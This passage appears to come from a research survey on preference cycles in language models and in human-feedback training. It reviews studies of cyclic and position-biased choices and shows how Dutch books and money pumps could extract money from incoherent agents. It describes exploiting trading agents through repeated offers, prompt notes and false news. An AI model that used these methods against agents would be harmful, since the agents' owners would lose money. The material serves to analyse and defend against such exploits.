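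*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports a length-corrected win rate of 44.75% for an agent trained with its combined model on a schedule that starts with the ranking and gradually adds the cyclic part. This is 1.75 points higher than with both parts at full weight throughout. The cyclic part's weight in round t is 1 − 1/√t, so it was 0 in round one and only 0.42 in round three, the last round. The better result came from using less of the cyclic part, so it is not evidence that agents benefit from learning cycles.

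### A Markov chain of revisions

Koriyama and Liang propose a method that revises answers instead of looking for an equilibrium. It starts with an answer x and draws a replacement y with a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × e^(U(x, y)),

where U(x, y) is larger the more people prefer y to x. Repeating this step produces a Markov chain, a random process in which each answer depends only on the one before. Over many steps, the share of time spent on each answer settles down, and these shares are the method's target.

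In the three-answer cycle, let U be the share of people who prefer y to x, minus one half, and suppose the starting model gives all three answers equally often. From A, the chain moves to C 39% of the time, stays at A 33% and moves to B 28%. In the long run, each answer has a one-third share, the same as in the Nash policy.

But the individual revisions still tend to follow the cycle, moving from A to C to B and back to A more often than in the opposite direction. If U is multiplied by a large enough number, they almost always move in this direction. A user who asked for repeated improvements would then get an answer preferred to the previous one each time, but return to the original after three revisions.

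Koriyama and Liang see an advantage in this for users who know when to stop. A user who has one favourite among the three answers needs an average of three independent draws from the Nash policy to get it. If each revision instead moves to the answer that most people prefer to the current one, the user needs only two answers on average, including the first. However, the revisions continue for as long as the user keeps asking.

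Koriyama and Liang prove that their method and Nash learning give nearly the same result when preferences are only slightly cyclic. Both results are close to what reward-based training would produce if it scored each answer by its average value of U against the starting model's answers. The first update matches reward-based training almost exactly, the second adds a small correction for the cyclic part, and later updates change little. If strong cycles are rare in human preferences, the choice between these methods may therefore matter much less than data quality. The results come from theory and simulations with 20 answers, not from training a language model.

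### From a ranking to an agent's choices

An agent's ranking of answers can differ from the scorer's, partly because the agent's answers also depend on the starting model. Suppose training raises the probability of answer A from 1% to 4% and that of answer B from 20% to 30%. If β is 1, the formula for the ideal agent implies that A's score is higher than B's by ln 4 − ln 1.5, or 0.98. The agent still gives B more than seven times as often as A.

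Maximising the average score also doesn't guarantee winning most comparisons, even if the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences perfectly. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three answers have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and the agent must give the first answer twice as often as the second. It gets the highest average score, 0.73, by giving the first answer two-thirds of the time and the second one-third of the time. But an agent that always gave the third answer would beat this agent in 50.5% of comparisons.

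An agent's stated choices are less closely tied to the scores. Asking it to choose between A and B, B and C, and C and A takes three separate prompts, so its choices can form a cycle even if the scores for the answers to each prompt are transitive. This is also true under direct preference optimization. That method gives each answer an implied score based on how much training raised its probability, but it does not require the agent to name the higher-scoring answer when asked to choose.

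The training objective has no term for consistency between prompts, so an agent that wasn't trained on such questions could answer them in a cycle without losing any reward. It might still answer consistently, because the same network writes answers and judges them. But it might also apply different criteria to different pairs, such as judging one pair of poems by rhyme and the next by imagery.

A cyclic pairwise model also doesn't imply that an agent trained towards it will have cyclic preferences. The agent might make transitive choices when asked, since its training rewarded it for writing answers that win comparisons, not for repeating the model's verdicts. Researchers have to ask the agent to choose between the options to find out whether its choices form a cycle.

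## Do language models' own choices form cycles?

Language models do make cyclic choices, but the strongest models rarely do so among three options picked at random from a varied list. Cycles are more common when the options are close in value, and answers often change with the order in which the options are presented. Some studies ask a model which outcome or task it prefers. Others ask it to judge answers or estimate what a user would pay, and their results are weaker evidence of what an agent would choose for itself.

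### Choices between outcomes and tasks

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and used the answers to estimate the probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other. They then estimated how often preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle. The rate fell steeply as models scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and was below 1% for the largest models.

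This is far below the 25% expected from guessing. If mistakes are independent, a model that errs on 1% of comparisons produces cycles in about 1% of triples. But the outcomes on the list differ so much that many comparisons may be easy.

The models' choices in that study had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models had to carry out what they chose. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions, most of them from the website Quora, and then answered it. In another, it picked one of two work tasks, such as a task for a software developer or an estate agent, and started on it. The questions came in 20 groups of ten, with one question from each of ten categories. Each model compared every pair within each group, so it made 900 choices, covering 2,400 triples of questions.

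More capable models produced fewer cycles. For the Quora-style questions, the correlation between a model's score on a capability index and the logarithm of its cycle rate was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line decline. Wang and colleagues repeated the calculation with six other measures of capability, including release date, and got correlations between −0.64 and −0.82. For the work tasks, the same six measures gave weaker correlations, between −0.41 and −0.63.

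### Position bias

Part of this trend comes from position bias, a tendency to favour an option because of where it appears in the prompt. Wang and colleagues shuffled the order of each pair and counted cycles in the raw choices, so a model with a strong position bias tends to have a higher cycle rate.

They measured the bias in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. A bias of 200 points means that a model choosing between two equally attractive options picks the one in its favoured position 76% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 483 points towards the first question, so it would pick the first of two equally attractive questions 94% of the time. For work tasks its bias was 964 points, or odds of about 257 to 1 in favour of the option in its favoured position.

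A bias this large can hide a clear preference. Suppose a model would choose A over B 76% of the time if it had no position bias. With a bias of 483 points towards the first option, it chooses A 98% of the time when A comes first, but only 16% when A comes second. If the order is random, it chooses A 57% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected from a coin flip. When this happens to all three comparisons in a triple, the chance of a cycle rises towards 25%.

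Six of the 20 models had a position bias of at least 200 points on the questions. Without them, the correlation weakens from −0.67 to −0.60. A correlation based only on the models' rank order weakens to −0.43, and chance would produce one at least that strong about 13% of the time. For work tasks, removing the seven most biased models leaves a correlation of only −0.25, so there is little evidence that capable models are more consistent about work tasks for any reason other than weaker position bias.

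Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all 20 models because they consider cyclic choices incoherent whatever causes them. This makes sense for predicting what an agent will do, since anyone who writes its prompts can put the option they want it to choose in the favoured position. But the remedy depends on the cause, because asking in both orders and averaging the answers can cancel position bias but would not remove a cyclic preference. Developers also can't simply correct for a fixed preference for the first option, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, favoured the second of two questions but the first of two work tasks.

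### Close options produce more cycles

Position bias influences a model's choices most when the model can barely distinguish the better option from the worse one. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using two older models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, as judges. Each judge compared answers to the same instructions from four sets of three other models, some close in quality and some far apart. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

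| Quality of the three models | Cycles, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Cycles, GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| A well ahead of B, B well ahead of C | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| A well ahead of B, B close to C | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| A close to B, B well ahead of C | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| A close to B, B close to C | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-4-Turbo produced about twice as many cycles when all three models were close as when they were far apart. Independent mistakes on 4% to 9% of comparisons would be enough to explain its cycle rates. GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to guessing in every case, so making the answers more alike could hardly make it worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that it could not detect differences in quality and so mostly followed its biases.

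They conclude that position bias contributes significantly to the cycles but is not the only cause. With stronger judges, they report reductions of 17% to 44% from showing each pair in both orders instead of one random order. Their judges date from 2023, but the newer judges described earlier, which compared long answers, still produced cycles in 4.7% to 15.3% of triples.

### What happens when one option improves?

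A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer A-plus, an improved version of A, to B. If it prefers A-plus to A but chooses B over A-plus, its preferences form a cycle. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) looked for this pattern using outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list.

Ajayi and colleagues turned each outcome into a "ladder" of seven versions, with three worse versions below the original and three better ones above it. One ladder, shown in MINT Lab's slide presentation of the study, *Incoherent Values?*, is about a person who is happy for ten minutes, and runs from a faint flicker of contentment to happiness more intense than the person has ever felt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new versions. The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to check that each ladder was in a clear order, and kept 100 of the 146 ladders.

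Each model compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death. It made each comparison 20 times, ten in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with an alternative gives a curve of seven percentages, one per step, showing how often the model chose that step over the alternative. A curve passes if it never falls as the steps get better. With 100 ladders and 30 alternatives, each model has 3,000 curves.

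On average, 59.5% of curves passed across 16 combinations of model and settings. Yet when models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. Their choices matched the ladder's order in direct comparisons, but not always when each version was compared with an unrelated alternative. For example, at two steps up the ladder, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose the person's happiness over the alligator's life less often, even though the happiness had increased. One was the top step, where the person's happiness goes from equalling their happiest moment to exceeding it.

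However, a falling curve shows a cycle in the model's majority choices only if the percentage drops from above 50% to below it, for instance from 60% to 40%. If a model chooses version 4 over the alternative 95% of the time and version 5 only 90% of the time, the curve fails, but the model still prefers both versions to the alternative. Ajayi and colleagues do not tabulate how often curves dropped below 50%, so the share of curves with a cycle could be well below 40.5%.

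Position bias may also explain some of the falls. The models ran at temperature 0, where they nearly always give their most probable answer, so repeating a prompt should add little information, at least when the model answers without reasoning. If all ten answers in each order agree, a version can win only 0%, 50% or 100% of its comparisons. A fall from 100% to 50% then means that the better version won in one order and lost in the other.

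A model can also pass the test without responding to the improvements. If it chooses the ladder over the alternative at every step, its curve is flat, which counts as coherent. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but its average curve was notably flat, and only 58% of its curves showed a statistically significant rise. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning responded to the improvements more often, with a significant rise in 86% of its curves, but it responded less smoothly, and its pass rate was only 25.3%.

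### Reasoning, size and training

Ajayi and colleagues ran six models with reasoning, where the model works through the question before answering, and without it. The table gives the share of curves that passed.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
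| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning made a bigger difference than size in the GPT-5.4 family. The smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it, and the medium-sized model did best in both columns. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, passed 60.0% of its curves without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 did with it. Only the GPT-5.4 family gained much from reasoning. Opus and Nemotron gained two to four percentage points, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid lost nearly nine.

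Reasoning could also account for part of the link that Wang and colleagues found between capability and coherence. They ran the six least capable of their 20 models without reasoning, while the six most capable all had reasoning available. On the Quora-style questions, position bias averaged 94 points for models with reasoning available and 230 for those without it. All six models with a bias of at least 200 points were in the group without reasoning. A fairer test of capability's effect would compare models of different strength with reasoning off for all of them, then on for all.

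These studies provide little evidence about whether training creates cycles. Ajayi and colleagues tested one base model, GLM-4.5 Base, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as an assistant. Only 10.1% of its curves passed, compared with 79.5% for GLM-4.5 Hybrid without reasoning. This suggests that training as an assistant made the model's choices more consistent. However, the researchers scored the base model from its token probabilities, which rarely tie, so very small falls may have counted against it. The later training also involves much more than pairwise comparisons, so other parts of it might explain all of the improvement.

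Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may reproduce contradictions in their training data. Their evidence is that models did worst on ladders about personal freedom and religion, where people disagree, and best on those about saving lives and species. But with only three ladders on personal freedom, one on religion and four on life and species, a few awkwardly worded ladders could explain the difference.

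### Do small steps add up?

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to put a price on differences between flights, flats and hotel rooms. Each model read a short description of what a user wanted, such as more space at a reasonable rent, then compared two offers and estimated how much the price of one would have to change for the user to like both equally. The answers are therefore guesses about someone else's preferences.

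If a model's answers are consistent, the value of moving from offer A to offer C must equal the value of moving from A to B plus the value of moving from B to C. Ford and colleagues checked this 96 times for each model, with 15 answers to every question. The direct estimate for A to C differed significantly from the sum of the two steps in 6% of cases for Qwen 3.6 27B and in 69% for Claude Opus 4.8. But the two estimates clearly favoured different offers in at most 4 of the 96 cases, so the inconsistencies were mostly in how much better an offer was rather than in which offer was better.

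In a smaller experiment, Ford and colleagues took two changes in the floor area of a flat and two in the length of a flight, and divided each into finer steps. The table gives the average gap between the direct estimate and the sum of the steps, as a percentage of the offers' average price.

| Model | 2 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.7% | 16.5% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.6% | 12.5% | 12.8% |
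| GPT-5.5 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 11.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 8.3% | 25.2% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.5% | 12.1% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.6% | 17.1% | 16.2% |

For a flat that rents for $2,000 a month, a 17% gap is $340. Small errors of the same kind can add up to a gap of about this size. If a model overvalues each step by $20, it overvalues 16 steps by $320. With only four changes, the averages are very uncertain, but every model had a larger gap at 8 and 16 steps than at two.

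The result resembles a spectrum argument, because a series of small judgments leads to a different answer from one direct comparison. It isn't a preference cycle, because a model can always prefer the larger flat and still give inconsistent prices. But an agent that traded at those prices could lose money on a round trip.

The wording of the question mattered even more than the number of steps. Ford and colleagues also asked each model for the most the user would pay for each item separately, then compared the difference between the two amounts with the model's direct estimate for the pair. The two estimates disagreed significantly in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, and in up to 6 of 48 cases they clearly implied a preference for different offers.

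### Moral choices

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles. For example, a boy throwing rocks at cows violates physical care, and a student copying a classmate's exam answers violates fairness. The researchers took the descriptions from an existing collection that people had rated for wrongness, and sorted them into six sets of seven, from more to less serious. They showed each model all 21 pairs in each set in both orders. Counting each order separately, the five models made 60 sets of choices.

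Wasson and colleagues read the probability that the model's first word would be "1" or "2" instead of asking the same question repeatedly. This works only if the model doesn't reason before answering, so all five models answered immediately. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick.

Of the 60 sets, 36 passed the weak stochastic transitivity test that Tversky used for people, which requires the more probable choices to fit a single ranking. Only 8 sets, six of them from GPT-5.2, passed a stricter test, which required the model to follow one ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair. The mixture model of preference, which allows a language model to switch between several rankings, fitted 13 sets.

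A result of 36 out of 60 is far better than guessing. Seven options form 21 pairs, which allow about 2.1 million patterns of choices, and only 5,040 of these (0.24%) are rankings. Each set contains 35 triples, and a single cyclic triple makes the set fail, so the 24 failures could in principle come from as few as 24 cyclic triples out of 2,100 across the 60 sets (1.1%).

The tests also allowed no margin of error. Wasson and colleagues had the exact probabilities, so a set could fail because the model chose one option with a probability of 49.9% instead of 50.1%. This makes their failure rates hard to compare with those from human experiments, which usually allow for chance.

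The effect of order is harder to excuse. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set of wrongs, the two orders produced different rankings, or the choices fitted a ranking in at most one order. In one set, Grok ranked a woman deliberately running over a squirrel as the worst of seven wrongs, but as the second least bad when the pairs appeared the other way round.

Position bias can create a ranking. If A always appears before B and C, and B always appears before C, a model that always picks the first option produces the ranking A, B, C without considering the options' content. Reversing the order of the options in each prompt reverses the ranking. Transitive answers in one order are therefore weak evidence of a real ranking unless the reversed order gives the same result.

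### Averaging can create a ranking

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over the six sets and both orders. The averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and the mixture model. All four ranked physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, much as most people do. A reader who saw only these averages might conclude that the models share stable moral priorities.

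Gemini's average fitted the mixture model, but none of its 12 separate sets did. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averages did not match the ranking from any individual set. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact, because averaging produced an order that was not in the individual sets.

A small example shows how this can happen. The table gives the probability of each choice in two sets of answers.

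| Choice | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| B over C | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| A over C | 20% | 90% | 55% |

Averaging can turn cycles into a ranking. Set 1 contains the cycle A over B, B over C, and C over A, and Set 2 contains the reverse cycle, but their average gives the ranking A, B, C. Averaging can also turn several rankings into a cycle, as majority voting does in a Condorcet cycle. Even after averaging, Llama 4's answers formed cycles in 11 of 35 triples (31%), more than guessing would produce.

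The six sets describe different wrongs, so a model with sensible values could rank the principles differently in each. But averaging over the sets is misleading, because the average describes none of the choices the model made.

Xu and colleagues found a similar gap between individual judgments and averages. When GPT-4-Turbo judged three answers to one instruction, it produced cycles in 4.0% to 8.5% of cases. When they averaged its verdicts over all the instructions to compare 20 models, they found no cycles among the models' win rates. The cycles mostly cancel out in the averages, which helps someone ranking models, but an agent makes its choices one at a time, without this averaging.

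Mazeika and colleagues' rate of less than 1% also comes from averages over both orders and several samples. Averaging is the right way to look for stable preferences because it removes much of the noise and position bias. But the resulting rate may underestimate how often an agent would choose in a cycle if it saw each pair only once, in an order someone else chose.

### Random triples and chosen chains

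A low rate of cycles in random triples is very weak evidence about spectrum arguments. The 500 outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' list make about 20.7 million triples. If ten of those outcomes were the experiences in the earlier table, which run from two years of torture to 39,366 years with a hangnail, only 120 triples would consist entirely of those experiences.

Suppose also that a model always preferred the shorter of two pains, except that it preferred the hangnail to the torture. Its choices would contain a cycle of ten experiences, but only eight cyclic triples. Researchers would have to draw about 1.8 million random triples to have an even chance of finding one of them. The model's measured cycle rate could be almost zero even if it would accept every step from the hangnail to the torture.

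Even if only 1% of random triples form cycles, someone looking for a cycle would find one after about 100 triples on average, and could then ask again to check that it was stable. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that they could find one sooner by choosing options that are close in value. The experiments on people are not comparable with a rate from random triples, because they used gambles designed to produce cycles and reported the share of people with a cycle, not the share of triples.

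None of the studies above takes a model through a complete spectrum argument. Ajayi and colleagues' ladders consist of small steps, but each step improves one feature without making anything else worse, so the top is better than the bottom. Ford and colleagues come closest, since they compare a chain of small steps with a direct judgment of its two ends, but they also change only one feature at a time. The torture case depends on a trade-off at every step, where the pain becomes slightly milder but lasts much longer.

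A suitable test would use a chain with that kind of trade-off and ask the model about every pair, including the two ends. Ten experiences make 45 pairs, so asking about each pair ten times in each order would take 900 questions, compared with the 4,200 that Ajayi and colleagues asked each model for every ladder. If the model accepted each small step in both orders but reversed its preference between the two ends, and did the same when the questions were reworded, position bias and random mistakes would be unlikely explanations.

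## Have trained models been exploited through incoherent answers?

Researchers have calculated profits that a trader could guarantee by exploiting language models' incoherent answers, but none of the studies below shows anyone taking money this way from an agent that trades for its owner. These profits vary widely between models and depend on how the researchers ask the questions. For an agent to lose real money, it would also have to be able to trade, meet the same trader repeatedly and not remember its earlier trades.

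### Betting against stock forecasts

The most detailed test uses forecasts, so it checks for Dutch books rather than preference cycles. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, the economists Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in certain ranges. Each prompt listed the stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days, divided by their standard deviation. They split the possible returns into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges combine into 14 events, such as a return between −1 and 1, excluding the empty combination and the one that covers every outcome. The models answered each question in a separate conversation, so they could not see their earlier answers.

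In one case, the stated probabilities were 40.00% for a return from −1 to 0, 38.33% for 0 to 1, and 81.67% for −1 to 1. The last figure should be the sum of the first two, 78.33%. A bettor could buy $100 bets on the two narrow ranges for $78.33 in total and sell a $100 bet on the wide range for $81.67. The payouts cancel out for any return, so the bettor keeps $3.34.

With 14 events there are many possible combinations of bets. Andrews and Sarkar find the best one by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity within fixed limits. The program chooses a stake bᵢ for each event i to maximise

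the minimum over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if the event happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. A negative stake is a bet against the event. Taking the minimum gives the guaranteed profit, and limiting the total stakes keeps that profit finite. In the example the stakes total $300, so the profit is 1.11%. The forecasts need a correction of the same size, because they add up once the first two probabilities are raised by 1.11 percentage points and the third is lowered by the same amount.

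Across 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.21% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9% for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.005%. Random variation also explains little, at least for GPT-OSS-120B, which answered 95% of the questions the same way in all five attempts.

Andrews and Sarkar then used GPT-OSS-120B to test the effect of wording. They added notes that should make no difference, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way". Most of these notes raised the guaranteed profit, some about tenfold. The largest increases came from an optimistic note about the stock and from one in which the user admits to knowing little about forecasting but has a gut feeling of around 70%. A note like the second could pull every answer towards 70%, even for an event and its opposite, whose probabilities should add up to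 100%. Anyone who writes part of an agent's prompt could therefore make its forecasts easier to exploit.

When the model instead saw all 14 questions at once, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. The model could make its answers consistent when it saw the questions together, so an exploiter would try to keep it from seeing them that way.

Andrews and Sarkar point out that nobody could bet against these forecasts, so the profits only measure incoherence. A small trading margin would also have removed most of the profits against GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model. If it bought bets only at 1 percentage point below its stated probability and sold them only at 1 point above, every bet would cost the bettor an extra 1% of the stake, and the average profit reached 1% in only 6 of the 100 cases. The same margin would barely protect Mistral Small 3.2.

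According to Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper's 2025 conference paper *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* constructs Dutch books from language models' incoherent probabilities and money pumps from their intransitive preferences. Chadwick and colleagues also correct the models' outputs afterwards, without retraining. Shifting the three stock forecasts by 1.11 points each would be a correction of this general kind. Andrews's description gives neither the size of the losses nor the procedure for the trades, so it supports the claim that such attacks are possible but not any estimate of how much they could extract.

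### Must a next-word predictor be exploitable?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that the problem is built into language models. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the system then picks the most probable word or draws one at random according to the probabilities. He argues that answers chosen this way cannot be coherent in general, even if the probabilities are. Earlier, *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) argued instead that the problem comes from the way language models handle negation and equivalent statements.

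In Goldstein's example, two events, A and B, cannot both happen. The model's probabilities for its answers reflect three views of how likely the events are, and each view is coherent.

| View | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

A model that always outputs its most probable answer gives 30% for A and 40% for B, following view 1. But it also gives 30% for "A or B", because views 2 and 3 agree on that figure and have a combined weight of 60%. At these prices, a bookmaker can sell the model a $100 bet on A for $30 and one on B for $40, then buy from it a $100 bet on "A or B" for $30. The model loses $40 whatever happens. Goldstein notes that a person with the same uncertainty would average the three views, which gives 21% for A, 25% for B and the sum of the two, 46%, for "A or B".

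The same argument applies to preferences. Suppose a model's probabilities reflect a 40% weight on the ranking A > B > C and 20% each on B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A. It then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each with 60% probability. If it always gives its most probable answer, its choices form a cycle. This is a Condorcet cycle in which rankings inside one model take the place of voters.

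Spreading probability over enough rankings does not guarantee such a cycle, contrary to Goldstein's claim. A model that puts 40% on A > B > C, 30% on A > C > B and 30% on B > A > C is also uncertain, but its most probable answers always give the ranking A > B > C. As with groups of people, only about 6% of the ways to divide weight among the six rankings of three options produce a cycle, although the chance of finding one somewhere grows with the number of options.

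According to Goldstein, drawing answers at random is riskier because two rankings are then enough for a money pump. The pump doesn't always require a cycle. If the rankings are A, B, C and B, A, C, the model always puts C last, so its answers about the three options can't form a cycle. A trader could still charge it to swap A for B in one conversation and B for A in another.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, reaches a related result without assuming that the model picks its most probable answer. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, and the two tend to write in different styles. A model that predicts this text perfectly might give the claim a probability of 60% when the question is written like the first author's text and 40% when it is written like the second's. A bettor can then buy a bet that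 pays $100 if the claim is true for $40 in the second style and sell it for $60 in the first, guaranteeing a $20 profit. In experiments on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Dragonevskiy found guaranteed profits of up to 15% of the stake from changing the question's format or negating it. He attributes this to the training objective rather than the architecture, because training never involves comparing answers to the same question in different styles.

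### Reinforcement and reasoning

Goldstein mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback only in a footnote, and considers it irrelevant because the trained model still chooses its words by their probabilities. But this training changes those probabilities. He expects a model to stay uncertain about preferences because human text varies and next-word training discourages extreme predictions. Neither reason applies well to a model rewarded for choosing the better option, since the reward could push nearly all the probability onto answers that fit one ranking. Goldstein accepts that his argument would not apply to a model that certain, although he thinks such certainty conflicts with how next-word predictors learn.

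Reinforcement learning won't necessarily remove the problem, because the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model should preserve some uncertainty, but the evidence suggests it can help. Andrews cites an experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes made a model's probabilities harder to exploit, even though the training did not reward consistency.

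Goldstein's argument is also weaker for agents that compute values before they answer. He accepts that a network might contain coherent values, but argues that its outputs would still be incoherent because it draws them from word probabilities. But a model that works through the three views in writing and arrives at 46% can then give "46%" a probability close to 1, so drawing from word probabilities need not make its answers incoherent. Reasoning doesn't guarantee coherence, since the calculation might come out differently in another conversation. An agent that looked up every option in one fixed table of scores, and followed it, would choose consistently.

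*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested how language models update probabilities as evidence arrives. The models generally broke Bayes' rule, the rule for how far evidence should move a probability, but did far better when they could reason at length and run code. Goldstein's argument therefore describes a real way for a language model to become exploitable, but it doesn't show that every agent built on one must be exploitable.

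Goldstein also identifies a limit, which is that within a single conversation the model can see its previous answers and make the next one consistent with them. After choosing A over B and B over C, it can choose A over C, even if it would have chosen C in a new conversation. Goldstein compares this to resolute choice. He suggests that people might use money pumps to take resources away from dangerous AI systems, and that short conversations could make this easier. An AI system that kept its own record of trades between conversations would be much harder to exploit this way.

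### What a real exploit would need

A trader who wanted to take money from a working agent would need four things.

- Authority to trade: the agent must be able to hand over money or goods without a person approving each deal. This is becoming more common. The references in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), a study of agents that trade options, include the brokerage Robinhood's announcement in May 2026 that it was open to AI agents.
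- Repeated offers: the trader must be able to reach the agent many times and supply each option in the cycle. An agent that buys only at public market prices gives a stranger no chance to charge it a private fee for each swap.
- No memory of earlier trades: the agent must not see, or must ignore, what it has already paid. A shop's agent that starts a new conversation with every customer might qualify, if its conversations share no record and the trader can pose as many customers.
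- Small fees: each fee must be too small to change the agent's answer but large enough to cover the trader's costs.

Trading agents can be misled more simply, with false news. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tested agents on past market data and found that each false piece of good news led an agent with $20,000 to place orders worth about $16,000 to $17,000. An agent with perfectly transitive preferences can still believe a false report, so this attack doesn't require incoherence. To profit from the orders, an attacker would need capital and access to a broker, and the study assumes the attacker has neither.

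### How fast a trader could drain an agent

An agent can also lose money through random mistakes, so a loss doesn't prove that its preferences are cyclic. Suppose an agent has no memory, and a trader charges it a fee for every swap. If the agent refuses an offer, the trader can repeat it in new conversations until the agent accepts by mistake.

One agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and accepts each trade around the cycle 60% of the time. The trader needs an average of 1/0.6 = 1.67 offers per acceptance, or five for all three trades. The agent then has its original option back and has lost 3f.

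Another agent has transitive preferences and prefers A to B, but chooses wrongly 10% of the time. If it starts with B, the trader needs an average of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 offers to sell it A and 1/0.1 = 10 to sell it B again. After about eleven offers, the agent has B back and has lost 2f.

| Agent | Average offers per round trip | Loss per round trip | Loss per 100 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic, accepts 60% of the time | 5 | 3f | 60f |
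| Cyclic, accepts 90% of the time | 3.3 | 3f | 90f |
| Transitive, wrong 10% of the time | 11.1 | 2f | 18f |
| Transitive, wrong 1% of the time | 101 | 2f | 2f |

With a fee of $1, the first cyclic agent loses $60 in 100 offers and the agent that errs 10% of the time loses $18. But much of the first agent's loss comes from inconsistency rather than the cycle. It chooses C over A 60% of the time and A over C the other 40%, so the trader could take $48 in 100 offers by swapping only those two options back and forth. The third option adds only $12. The cycle matters much more when the agent's choices are reliable: an agent that follows a cycle 90% of the time loses five times as much as one that follows a ranking between two options 90% of the time.

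Longer rankings make mistakes more expensive. If an agent ranks three options and errs 10% of the time on every pair, the trader can sell it two improvements and then wait for it to mistakenly trade the best option for the worst. The trader gains 3f in about 12 offers, or about 25f per 100 offers. Real agents probably make fewer mistakes between the best and worst options, which would slow the trader down.

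A transitive agent could lose even more through position bias than a cyclic agent would through a weak cycle. In the earlier example based on Llama 3.3 70B's bias, a model that preferred A still chose B 84% of the time when B came first, and chose A 98% of the time when A came first. A trader who always listed the offered option first would need only about 2.2 offers to move the model from A to B and back, and would take about 90f in 100 offers. That bias came from choices between questions to answer, so it may differ for trades.

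These figures assume that a refused offer has a fresh chance of being accepted each time it is repeated. If the agent always gives its most probable answer, repeating a prompt produces the same answer. The transitive agents in the table then lose nothing, while both cyclic agents accept every trade and lose 100f in 100 offers.

In either case, an agent can limit its losses by keeping a record of past trades and refusing to pay for anything it has already traded away. The cyclic agent pays f to swap A for C and another f to swap C for B, then stops because it has already traded away A. The transitive agent pays f to swap B for A and keeps A, which it prefers.

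## What does it cost to remove the cycles?

To remove a preference cycle, a developer has to overrule or discard at least one of the judgments that form it. The developer can do this when ranking the options, filtering the data, questioning the judge or training the model. An agent can also avoid losses without giup its cyclic preferences, for instance by keeping a record of its trades or sticking to a plan. A Nash policy likewise leaves the cycle in people's preferences unchanged.

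### Splitting comparisons into a ranking and a remainder

HodgeRank generalizes the earlier split of preference strengths into a ranking and a cyclic part. It uses least squares to choose the scores whose differences come closest to the strengths, and the cyclic part is what remains after subtracting those differences from the strengths.

Suppose the strengths, measured in log-odds, are 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 0.5 for C over A. People then make these choices 88%, 88% and 62% of the time. The strengths sum to 4.5 around the loop, so each comparison has a remainder of 4.5/3 = 1.5.

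| Comparison | Strength | Explained by scores | Circular remainder |
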